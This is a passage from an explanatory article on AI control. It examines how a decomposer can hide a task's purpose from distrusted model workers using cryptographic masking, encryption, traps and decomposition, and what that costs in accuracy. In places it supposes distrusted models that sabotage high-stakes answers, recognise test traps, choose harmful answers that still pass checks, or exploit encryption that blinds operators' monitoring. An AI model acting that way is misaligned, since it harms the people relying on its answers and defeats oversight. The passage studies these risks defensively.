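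Reuse therefore limits the leakage to what a single use of the disguise reveals about all the numbers that pass through it. That can still be a lot, as when one multiplier exposes every margin. Reuse also makes subtasks easier to link, because an observer that keeps seeing the same unusual number can tell that they belong together. Which option is safer depends on whether the observer can link the subtasks anyway. A cloud operator usually can, because the subtasks come from the same account, so the decomposer should reuse the disguise. A worker that keeps no memory usually can't, so a new disguise each time is safer, as long as no worker receives two versions.

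The same reasoning applies to wording. If the decomposer paraphrases the same subtask differently every day, each version may contain another clue about the original. A standard form produces the same text every time, so repeating it reveals only that the client asked again.

Disguising the same data again reveals nothing more if the output depends on the data only through a property that the disguise always preserves. Suppose the decomposer draws as many random numbers as the authority has real ones, without looking at the real ones, and replaces each real number with the random number of the same rank. However many times it does this, the observer learns only the order of the real numbers. In the experiment, the leaks built up because the replacements also depended on how large the real numbers were. But even the order can be sensitive, and if the secret is how the authority ranks its hospitals,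 the first use of this disguise reveals it.

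## What secure and blind computation can and cannot hide

Differential privacy limits how much an observer can learn from a message. Some cryptographic methods go further and let a client get help with a problem while revealing only its length to the helper. They work for many numerical calculations, and they can hide a prompt from the company whose server runs a language model. But the safety use requires hiding the prompt from the model itself, which these methods don't do.

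### Getting an answer without revealing the question

*Instance hiding* is the closest formal match to what a decomposer wants. A client with little computing power wants a stronger helper to work out $f(x)$ without learning $x$. Take the function $f(x) = 7x \bmod 101$, the remainder when $7x$ is divided by 101, and let the secret be 23. The client could easily do this sum itself, but the same steps work for harder functions of this kind:

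1. It picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 60.
2. It asks one helper for $f(23 + 60) = f(83)$, which is 76.
3. It asks another helper for $f(60)$, which is 16.
4. It subtracts 16 from 76 and gets 60, which is indeed $7 \times 23 \bmod 101$. (The match with the random number is a coincidence.)

The subtraction works because $f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)$, up to a multiple of 101. The helper that receives 83 learns nothing about the secret, because it was equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 100 whatever the secret was. The other helper sees only the random number. But if the two helpers share their numbers, they can subtract 60 from 83 and get the secret. Both also know that the client is multiplying by 7, so the method hides the data but not the operation.

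A function has a *random self-reduction* if a client can turn any question about it into random questions about the same function and then work out the answer to the original question from the replies. The probability distribution of each random question, taken alone, must not depend on the original question.

For some functions, the client needs only one helper. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (Beaver, 1990) describes a scheme for the *discrete logarithm*, the exponent $e$ for which $g^e$ leaves remainder $x$ when divided by a prime $p$. The client picks a random $r$ and sends the helper $x g^r \bmod p$. Multiplying by $g^r$ adds $r$ to the exponent, so the client subtracts $r$ from the helper's answer to get $e$.

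For example, let $p = 11$, $g = 2$ and $x = 9$, and let the client pick $r = 7$. Since $2^7$ leaves remainder 7 when divided by 11, the client multiplies 9 by 7 and sends the remainder, 8. The helper answers 3, because $2^3 = 8$. The client calculates $3 - 7 = -4$, which is equivalent to 6 because the remainders repeat every ten powers. This is correct because $2^6 = 64$ leaves remainder 9. The helper learns $p$ and $g$ but nothing about $x$.

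### How many helpers it takes

That scheme comes from the computer scientists Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, who were the first to study instance hiding formally. They also asked whether other hard problems have similar schemes. Their main result concerns *SAT*, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and every problem at least as hard, including many kinds of scheduling and planning. They proved that a single helper can't solve such a problem for a client while learning only the question's length, unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. The hierarchy is a sequence of classes of ever harder problems. It would collapse if the classes stopped growing at some level, which most computer scientists believe doesn't happen.

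The proof assumes that the client always gets the right answer and that the helper has unlimited computing power. So it doesn't rule out schemes that leak a little more than the length, or that rely on encryption the helper can't break. Beaver proves, without any unproved assumption, that almost all yes-or-no functions have no one-helper scheme that reveals only the length.

Extra helpers make a large difference. Beaver and Feigenbaum showed that two are enough for any function if they never communicate before or during the job. If the helpers can plan together beforehand but can't communicate during the job, roughly one helper per bit of the question is enough. Both results allow the helpers unlimited computing power. The two-helper scheme gives each helper a huge table of random-looking data that the other must never see.

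A decomposer whose workers are copies of one model should assume that they have planned together, since they share everything they learned in training. The safer choice is then the scheme with many helpers, which hides each bit of the question on a random line. Say a hospital is in trouble if its ward is full and it has no reserve. Write each fact as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that multiplying them gives the answer. If both are true, the client picks two random lines that equal 1 at zero, such as $1 + 2u$ and $1 + 3u$, and keeps only remainders after dividing by 5. It sends each helper the values of the two lines at that helper's number, and the helper multiplies them:

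| Helper | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 and 0 | 0 |

The product of two lines is a parabola, and three points determine it. Its value at zero is three times the first reply, minus three times the second, plus the third. That gives 6, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the hospital is in trouble. Each helper sees two random numbers, but any two helpers could work out the lines by combining their numbers.

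The method is impractical for a subtask written in English. Fifty words take up about 2,400 bits as ordinary text, so it would need about 2,400 helpers, and the polynomial they would evaluate could have up to $2^{2400}$ terms. Using two helpers that may have planned together is unlikely to work for hard problems either. In *Bounded Simultaneous Messages*, Bogdanov, Dinesh and colleagues (2023) cite a proof that, under a standard assumption, SAT has no efficient scheme in which each of two helpers returns one bit. They didn't know whether the same is true for longer replies.

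### Computing on divided secrets

*Secure multiparty computation* lets several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. In Beaver's example, a company's trustees want to vote secretly by telephone without trusting anyone to count the votes.

Addition is the easy part. Suppose St Mary's needs 40 ventilators, Lakeside needs 30, and three servers have to compute the total. Each hospital splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it, again ignoring multiples of 101, and sends one share to each server. Each server then adds the two shares it holds.

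| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Mary's | 12 | 77 | 52 | 40 |
| Lakeside | 95 | 8 | 28 | 30 |
| Server's total | 6 | 85 | 80 | 70 |

Anyone who adds the three totals gets 70, but even two servers working together can't tell what either hospital asked for.

To multiply two shared secrets $x$ and $y$, the servers have to communicate. They start with shares of two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and of their product $c$, prepared in advance. They reveal $x - a$ and $y - b$ to one another, which is safe because $a$ and $b$ are random. Then they use

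$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b)$$

Every term on the right contains at most one number that is still secret, so each server can calculate its own share of the product without further messages. Any calculation, including a language model's, can be at least approximated by additions and multiplications. The servers learn nothing beyond the result unless too many of them pool their shares. The result can still reveal secret inputs, as when a unanimous vote shows how everybody voted.

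### Computing on encrypted data

*Homomorphic encryption* needs only one server. *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes it as encryption in which arithmetic on the encrypted numbers has a regular effect on the original numbers. The basic form of RSA, a widely used encryption method, has this property for multiplication. In a toy version, the client encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. A server that multiplies 8 by 31 and takes the remainder gets 17, which is the encrypted form of 8, the product of 2 and 4.

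A *fully homomorphic* scheme allows both addition and multiplication, and therefore any calculation. Nobody knew whether one could exist until Craig Gentry constructed one in 2009. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, used a later scheme to run one of Meta's language models:

1. The client turns its prompt into numbers, encrypts them, and sends them along with special keys that let the server compute but not decrypt.
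2. The server applies the model's weights to the encrypted numbers. It can add, multiply and rearrange them, but it can't take an exponential or a square root, so it replaces such steps with polynomials that give nearly the same results.
3. Each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further work. The server regularly restores it with a slow procedure called *bootstrapping*.
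4. The client decrypts the result.

In Fan and colleagues' method, the prompt and everything calculated from it stay encrypted on the server, so whoever runs the server can't see the context or the operation, but can see how long the prompt is and how long the calculation takes. The researchers assume that the server follows the procedure, so their method doesn't protect against a server that changes the calculation.

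### What an encrypted model costs

Encrypted inference has become much faster, but it's still extremely slow. Fan and colleagues' system took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 1,652 seconds for an adaptation of an earlier method. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same prompt length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

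Those times cover reading the prompt. Writing an answer takes longer, because the model produces it one token at a time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time per token to under 100 seconds. At 100 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours.

All three systems run Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 private-inference systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and projected how four of them would scale to larger models. The table shows the time to produce one token.

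| Method | Published, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, with keys prepared in advance | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three servers holding shares | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, shares and encryption combined | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Encryption alone, one request at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

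An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds. The systems in the table make different assumptions and leave out different overheads, so the table doesn't rank them fairly. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 possible pairs of the 62 systems and found only one with directly comparable results. The fastest method leaves out the keys, which come to 255–419 gigabytes per request at the published sizes and about 1.4 terabytes at 70 billion parameters. The methods that use several parties also exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token at that size. On a 100-megabit connection, sending that data would take 24 to 77 minutes per token, however fast the computers were.

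Agyemang and colleagues are more optimistic about multiparty computation, which they put at 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary inference. For models with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project that the four methods would be 1,000 to 100,000 times slower.

The largest model in the review to run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record that had stood since 2024. A client with the resources for encrypted inference can usually run a model of this size on its own machines, where it needs no encryption. For example, the PAPILLON experiments on editing prompts used Llama 3.1 8B as the trusted local model. So encryption doesn't yet give a client private access to the kind of model it would use the cloud for.

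Secure hardware is the practical alternative. The client checks a signed statement of what software is running in a sealed-off part of the server's processor, then sends its request there. The same model runs at close to full speed, and most of the operator's staff can't look inside. But the client has to trust the manufacturer, and Agyemang and colleagues warn that information can still leak through side channels such as timing.

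### The operator is blind but the model is not

Even if encryption were free, it wouldn't keep a distrusted model from learning the purpose. The company that operates the server and the model that runs on it are different observers, and encryption blinds only the company. This follows from the property that makes homomorphic encryption useful:

$$\text{Decrypt}\big(\text{Evaluate}(f, \text{Encrypt}(x))\big) = f(x)$$

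Here $x$ is the prompt and $f$ is the whole model, including anything it infers about the prompt and anything it does as a result. (With the schemes used for language models, the two sides are only approximately equal.) Suppose a model gives bad advice whenever it infers that lives depend on the answer. If $x$ is about ventilators in an epidemic, then $f(x)$ is bad advice, and the client decrypts that bad advice. The numbers being processed are meaningless to the server, but they encode every step of the model's reasoning about hospitals.

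The same goes for secret shares and secure hardware, since the same model does the same calculation. In the philosophy of mind, *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* similarly argues that if digital computers can be conscious, homomorphically encrypted versions of them can be too. The safety point does not require consciousness, because a model can act on a purpose without being conscious.

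Encryption could make a distrusted model more dangerous. An operator that normally scans prompts for misuse or examines a model's activations for signs of deception can't do either when everything is encrypted. The decomposer has the key and could do the checking itself, but only if the server sent it the encrypted activations, which would be an enormous amount of data.

The decomposer could instead encrypt the subtask and prompt the model with the ciphertext. If the encryption is strong, the ciphertext looks like random characters, and the model can't do the task. A model that did better with the ciphertext than with random characters would have partly broken the encryption. If the encryption is weak, such as a simple letter substitution, a capable model may decode the subtask and do it, but then it has read the subtask.

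### Why a sentence can't be masked like a number

Instance hiding blinds the helper itself. In the first example, a helper would learn nothing from the number 83, however intelligent it was. A decomposer would ideally do the same with sentences by combining the real subtask with random text, asking about the mixture, and removing the effect of the random text from the answer.

That takes two things that language doesn't have. The first is a way to mix questions so that every mixture is equally likely whatever the real question was. Adding a random number and taking the remainder does this for numbers, but a random string of words is almost always nonsense. The second is a rule for recovering the real answer. The rule for numbers was $f(x + r) - f(r) = f(x)$. Nobody has a way to combine "Which hospital needs ventilators most?" with a random question so that subtracting the answer to the random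 question leaves the answer to the real one.

A language model turns words into lists of numbers, which a program can add. But unlike a simple multiplication such as $7x$, the model's calculation contains many steps for which the output for a sum isn't the sum of the outputs, so the random part doesn't cancel. Those steps also account for most of the overhead of encrypted inference, according to Das and colleagues.

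Restating a subtask as a different problem, with a private recovery map, is the nearest substitute, but the worker still sees a meaningful problem.

### Subtasks that are really algebra

These methods carry over best to a job with a large mathematical part. A decomposer could extract that part, mask it, and send it to workers who would learn nothing from the numbers.

Multiplying two large secret matrices, $A$ and $B$, works the same way as the example with three helpers. The decomposer picks random matrices $S$ and $T$ and sends helper $i$ the matrices $A + iS$ and $B + iT$, with all the arithmetic done on remainders after dividing by a prime. Each helper multiplies its pair and returns a matrix $Z_i$. Then

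$$AB = 3Z_1 - 3Z_2 + Z_3$$

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the decomposer does a few hundred million to a few billion simple steps, while each helper does about a trillion by the usual method. Atallah and Rice's disguises need only one helper, but this scheme reveals nothing even to a helper that knows how the scheme works. The protection fails if two helpers compare what they received.

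Random questions also prevent targeted sabotage, which matters more for safety than for privacy. Suppose each of the two helpers in the first example answers 1% of possible questions wrongly. Neither can aim its errors at the secrets that matter, because each gets a random question every time. The final answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, whatever the secret is. If the client runs the process three times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 0.1%, assuming that the errors depend only on the question. Beaver notes that this kind of reduction led to a theory of program testing.

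However, a decomposer rarely needs a distrusted language model for work like this, because an ordinary program multiplies matrices faster and can't infer what they are for. The decomposer needs the model for tasks like reading ward reports and judging which hospital is most at risk, where the masks don't work. It can still withhold the numerical part of the job from the model.

### Blind quantum computing

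When a computation has the right mathematical structure, a client can hide the operation as well as the data. In *universal blind quantum computation*, for example, a client with very little quantum equipment has a server run a quantum program without revealing the program to it. *Succinct Blind Quantum Computation Using a Random Oracle* (Zhang, 2021) requires that the server be unable to tell the real program from a string of zeros of the same length.

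The standard protocol, published by Broadbent, Fitzsimons and Kashefi in 2009, again uses random masks. The client prepares quantum bits, or *qubits*, each rotated by a secret random angle, and sends them to the server. The server links them and measures each one at an angle the client specifies. The client adds the secret rotation to the angle the program calls for, so the two rotations cancel in the measurement, but the server sees only a random angle. Half the time, the client also adds a half turn, which reverses the result, and then reverses the result back. The client must prepare more qubits for larger programs, but Zhang designed a protocol in which the client's quantum work stays the same.

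Fitzsimons and Kashefi later extended the protocol to catch a server that cheats. The client makes some qubits into *traps*, which play no part in the program and whose results it knows in advance. The server can't tell a trap from a working qubit, so if it tampers with any of them, it risks producing a wrong result on a trap and being caught. A decomposer that hides test questions among real subtasks is trying to catch cheating in the same way. The protocol's masks guarantee that the server can't recognize the traps, but a language model might recognize a test written in ordinary language.

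### A disguise that only looked like encryption

A method can resemble instance hiding without providing its security. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) designed *InstaHide* to let organizations such as hospitals train an image model together without revealing patients' scans. InstaHide blends each private image in random proportions with several others, which in the main example are another private image and two public ones. It then flips the sign of each pixel's value at random, so 0.3 may become −0.3. The model trains directly on the scrambled images, with only a small loss of accuracy.

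The sign flips imitate a form of instance hiding in which the client adds random bits to its data. The random bits make every possible string equally likely, so the result reveals nothing about the original. But flipping a number's sign leaves its magnitude visible, as when 0.3 becomes -0.3, so the images' security depended on how hard it was to undo the blending.

The InstaHide paper showed that blending alone was weak. If an image is blended with three others from a public collection of a million, an attacker can find those three by comparing the blend with each public image separately. This takes only a few million steps, whereas trying every combination would take about $10^{18}$. The paper claimed that the sign flips prevented this attack, and supported the claim with a mathematical argument and tests against known attacks.

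Later the same year, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) demonstrated practical attacks on InstaHide in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* They also proved that no method of this general type can meet a stricter definition of privacy. The InstaHide researchers added a footnote to their paper acknowledging that their security analysis might need revision.

Restated subtasks are in much the same position as InstaHide before the attack. They have to keep enough structure for an ordinary model to work with, and although they have done well in tests against particular observers, no proof covers untested ones. A decomposer shouldn't call a subtask "encrypted" just because a model failed to guess its purpose.

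### Locking up the AI instead of the task

Homomorphic encryption might be more useful for safety as a way to keep an AI from affecting the world than as a way to hide information from it. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed encrypting a dangerous AI and all its data, then running it without ever decrypting it. The AI could think and study whatever it was given, but everything it produced would be unreadable, including physical traces of its calculations such as heat and radio waves. Any detectable effect it had on the outside world would amount to breaking the encryption, because an observer could then tell the AI from a harmless program.

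To get something useful out of the box, its owner also runs a checking program under encryption. The owner decrypts one bit, which shows whether the AI's output passed the check, and decrypts more only if it did. Christiano originally imagined asking the AI to design a provably friendly successor. A commenter objected that proving a mind friendly would take much stronger methods if a hostile superintelligence had built it than if well-meaning people had. Christiano agreed that the check was the scheme's weak point but maintained that the encryption would hold.

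*FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) argues that boxing an AI with homomorphic encryption would take too much computation to matter. It estimates that the encryption makes computation 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower, and it considers boxing an AI from the start of training, which takes far more computation than running a finished model. It also warns that whoever held the keys to a boxed superintelligence would have a dangerous amount of power. Dividing the keys and the computation among many parties would spread that power, but the post estimates that this would make the process at least another 100 times slower.

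Christiano's box works because the AI inside it reads and reasons just as it would outside, which is also why encryption can't hide a subtask's purpose from the model doing it. The checking step doesn't depend on encryption, so a decomposer could use it with any worker. If a subtask has exactly one right answer and the decomposer can verify it, a worker that knows the purpose can't substitute a harmful answer without being caught. But if several answers would pass the check, knowing the purpose would help the worker pick the most harmful one.

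## What the work loses when the worker does not know its purpose

Each technique for hiding a purpose has its own drawbacks, such as the extra calls that decoys require. All of them also leave the worker with less information, because it doesn't know what its answer is for. This makes a good answer impossible on some subtasks but doesn't affect others.

### How missing context spoils an answer

The edited ventilator subtask gave site A priority 3 and site B priority 1. In the original, A's intensive-care ward was full, which showed that 3 meant more urgent, but the decomposer deleted that detail. Many organizations use 1 for their most urgent cases, so a worker could read the scale backwards, give B all 30 units it asked for, and leave A 10 short.

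The worker may also choose the wrong level of detail. If its subtask is to summarize a ward report, it can't tell whether the next step needs the exact number of free beds or a general impression of how the ward is coping.

A worker that doesn't know the purpose of its task also doesn't know which mistakes matter most. Suppose a hospital will need between 20 and 40 ventilators next week, with every number equally likely, and a worker has to say how many to send. Without further information, 30 is a sensible answer. But if a missing ventilator does nine times as much harm as a spare one, the best answer is 38. If each spare ventilator counts as 1 unit of harm and each missing one as 9, the expected harm is about 26 with 30 ventilators and about 9 with 38. The decomposer can state the nine-to-one ratio without mentioning hospitals, though the worker may guess from such a lopsided ratio that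 something serious is at stake.

Isolated workers can give answers that are reasonable on their own but don't fit together. If twelve workers each rate a different hospital's urgency from 1 to 10, one worker's 7 may mean the same as another's 9, and the ranking will partly reflect how strict each worker was.

The worker also can't point out that the decomposer has asked the wrong question. Someone who knew the 60 units were ventilators might ask whether the hospitals had enough nurses to run them, but a worker dividing "60 units" between A and B has no reason to ask.

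Part of this loss is unavoidable, however capable the worker is. Suppose ten equally likely jobs lead the decomposer to send exactly the same text, and seven of them call for one answer while three call for another. A worker that sees only the text can be right at most 70% of the time. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give the general rule. Let $C$ be the full context, $M$ a message that somebody made from it, and $P_e$ the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve with the given information. Then

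$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$$

Anyone who has $C$ can produce $M$, so having the full context can't lower the best achievable accuracy. This is the same reasoning as for the data-processing inequality.

The work loses nothing when the purpose is hidden if all the jobs that lead to the same subtask text have the same right answer. A standard form hides the purpose by giving many jobs the same text, so the decomposer has to make sure those jobs also share an answer.

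### Answering subquestions in isolation

An early measurement comes from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether a model's written reasoning shows how it really reached its answer. An early Claude model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions under three arrangements. In the first, it reasoned step by step. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them one after another in the same context. In the third, a separate copy answered each subquestion without seeing the original question, and the model then chose a final answer using the question and all the replies.

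The researchers tested whether the model relied on its written reasoning by inserting a mistake into it and checking whether the final answer changed. They also added a user remark that favored a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost to a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
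| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions lowered the score by almost nothing, but answering them in isolation lowered it by 3.8 points. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question. The model sometimes repeated such a subquestion unchanged and again got no answer. The isolated method still scored higher than answering directly after seeing a few examples, which scored 79.7%.

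These were short factual questions that split neatly into parts, such as whether one band formed before another. The model is also several generations old. A current model would probably write clearer subquestions, but it couldn't recover facts the decomposer left out on purpose.

### Working from incomplete instructions

Models tend to fill gaps in their instructions with guesses. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and revealed at most one per message. In one problem, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first piece contained only the question of how long it would be before he was ready for a snowball fight. A model that answers at that point has to invent the number of snowballs.

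Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when models received an instruction one piece at a time instead of all at once. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on writing code and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models that received all the pieces together as a list kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models made early assumptions, proposed complete answers too soon, and then relied on those answers even when later pieces contradicted them. The two reasoning models did no better than the others.

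The first piece always gave the overall goal, so the models were missing details rather than the purpose. All 15 models are also old now. The experiment is still useful to a decomposer because it shows what happens when a worker starts with too little information and gets the rest later. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with full instructions and 59.1 when the instructions came in pieces. Repeating every piece in a final message raised its score only to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it got the same pieces together from the start. If a worker has misunderstood its subtask, the decomposer should therefore send a corrected version to a fresh copy instead of explaining the mistake in the same conversation.

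The results also varied much more from run to run when instructions came in pieces. For the same instruction, the best and worst runs differed by about 50 points on average. *What Prompts Don't Say*, a 2025 paper on incomplete prompts, reports similar inconsistency across 60 requirements that prompts either stated or omitted. Models often guessed the missing requirements, but not reliably, and the guesses were more likely to get worse when the developer updated the model. A decomposer can use this variation by sending a subtask to several copies of the model. If their answers disagree, the subtask may leave out something they need. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since all the copies may have made the same assumption.

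### Dividing the context among several agents

Many researchers have compared one model working alone with a team of models that divide the work. They weren't trying to hide the purpose, so their results measure only what happens when no model has the whole context.

The effect depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, with the same limit on total steps for teams and single agents. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator averaged 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On planning how to craft objects in the game Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8% and the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%.

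The contrast is clearest in the teams whose members couldn't communicate, which scored 57% higher than a single agent on finance and 70% lower on crafting. Several agents could look into different finance sources at the same time, but each crafting move depended on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, put the stone in place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used up its steps on messages.

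Some of the reported gains from teams come from extra computation rather than dividing the work. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and take a vote. Tran and Kiela gave teams and single models the same number of reasoning tokens on multi-step factual questions. With 500 tokens, single models averaged 39.0%, and teams that solved separate subtasks in parallel averaged 34.2%. The single model fell clearly behind only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

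Missing context can badly hurt performance even when every agent is cooperative. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) simulated about 7,950 customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In the team version, one agent talked to the customer and made plans, a second worked with the database, and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate averaged 28 points lower.

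Only the database agent had the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of the planning agent's orders to change a record didn't go through exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a version that fixed this but didn't run it on the full set of conversations, so nobody knows how much of the 28 points it would recover. The limit on tokens also hurt the team. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in the two cases where earlier research predicted that a team would help, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

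A planner can also help by finding out how things fit together and telling the executor. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner and executor that had the same tools, on 729 office-software tasks. The pair scored 6.8 points higher than the single agent on a system where tasks often involve creating several linked records, and slightly lower on another. The planner's exploration turned up information that an agent working step by step was more likely to miss. A decomposer that hides the purpose may have to withhold some of this information.

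The hardest jobs to divide are those in which each fact means little without the others. Psychologists study this with *hidden profile* tasks. Everyone in a group knows some facts that favor a wrong choice, and each member also has a private fact. The right choice becomes clear only when they combine the private facts. *Consilience*, a 2026 paper, cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, who found that these groups spent more time on the facts everyone knew and were less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts. The paper also reports that groups of language models make many of the same mistakes.

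Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an extreme example. Three workers each know one random bit, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Two workers who compare notes still learn nothing about the answer, because it takes all three bits to work it out. The decomposer has all the facts, so it can avoid this problem by combining them itself. But it often asks for help because its own model isn't good enough to judge how everything fits together.

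### Tasks that tolerate isolation

A worker can do a subtask well in isolation when the right answer depends only on what the subtask contains. Laban and colleagues tested translation in addition to their six main tasks. Revealing ten-sentence German documents two sentences at a time did not make either of the two models they tried noticeably worse, because most sentences can be translated without knowing what comes later. There are exceptions, such as sentences where the German word *Bank* could mean either a bench or a financial institution, and the researchers warn that their scoring method misses some problems of this kind.

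The most impressive example comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, which used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. Separate calls to the small model GPT-4.1 mini handled each move, and the system got every one right. Each call received the rules, the overall strategy, the current position and the last move, which was enough to determine the next move.

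The system repeated each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

When $p$ is 99.9% and $k$ is 3, a wrong answer wins about one time in a billion, so the whole job has a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error. The system also threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

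Voting corrects random errors, but it can't supply missing context. If the decomposer deletes a detail and 60% of copies then misread the subtask in the same way, a single copy is right 40% of the time, but an answer that wins with a three-vote lead is right only 23% of the time.

The puzzle also shows how much someone has to do beforehand for workers to get by with so little. The researchers put the strategy in every prompt to test whether models could carry out a plan, not devise one. They leave open-ended planning for future work. The system also didn't hide the purpose, because every prompt included the rules of a famous puzzle.

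### When knowing less helps

Some context makes answers worse. In the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, a wrong hint from the user hurt step-by-step reasoning so much more than the isolated method that the isolated method scored higher, roughly 73% to 65%. The workers that answered the subquestions never saw the hint, so it could affect only how the model split the question and chose the final answer. Isolation made no clear difference to a subtler bias, in which the right answer to every example was option A.

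Hiding which person is the user can reduce flattery in the same way. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (January 2026) tested two models on disputes between the user and someone else. The researchers gave each model the verdict of a copy of itself that saw the same dispute with "my side" and "their side" replaced by labels such as "Person D's side". The models followed the blinded copy's verdict in 85% and 79% of cases. This made them much less biased toward the user, but some bias remained, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models sometimes favored the user knowingly.

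The models could also have asked a blinded copy, but they rarely did, and they often gave it too little information when they did. A decomposer could avoid both problems by writing the blinded version itself and using the copy's verdict directly.

Knowing the purpose of a job can bias the worker. A worker that knows the health authority wants to close Lakeside may find reasons to rate Lakeside's needs as low. It would probably rate them more fairly if it saw only the ward report, as long as the report contained everything relevant to urgency.

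Irrelevant context can also distract a model. Tran and Kiela point out that their inequality compares the best possible uses of the context, and a real model may use a long or cluttered context badly. A well-chosen extract can then produce a better answer than the full text. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that putting every requirement into one prompt hurt performance because the models struggled to follow long, complex instructions. So a decomposer may improve accuracy by removing clutter, but the same edit may also reduce accuracy if it removes something the worker needs.

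### People who don't know what their work is for

Missing context can also affect how hard people work. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that the work would help researchers identify tumor cells, and thanked them for it. They told a second group only to mark "objects of interest". A third group got the same neutral description and a warning that nobody would keep their work. None of the workers knew they were in an experiment. Pay started at 10 cents for the first image and fell by a cent with each image until it reached 2 cents.

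| Result | Knew the purpose | Did not know | Knew the work would go to waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Marked five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the center | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

People who knew the purpose did more work but weren't significantly more accurate. Everyone had exact instructions on what to mark, so knowing the purpose affected motivation but added little useful information. Expecting the work to go to waste reduced accuracy by about 7 points in the main analysis. Those who knew the purpose were also thanked, which may explain part of their extra effort, and the accuracy figures exclude people who gave up before finishing an image.

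Language models may not respond to purpose as people do. If they do, the third group's results would matter for decoys, since a worker might take less care with an answer that seems unlikely to be used. The experiment also produced two accidental examples of purpose leakage. One worker in the second group assumed that the objects were cells, and another suggested using Mechanical Turk for similar work in pathology.

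### Refusals and honesty toward the worker

A worker that doesn't know the purpose of a harmful job can't decline it or warn anyone about it.

Hiding the purpose also raises the question of how honest people should be with AI models. Deleting details or using a standard form leaves out the purpose without stating anything false, and the decomposer can openly say that it has removed the context. A made-up story about a communications network, however, gives the worker false information, and a decoy falsely implies that somebody wants the answer.

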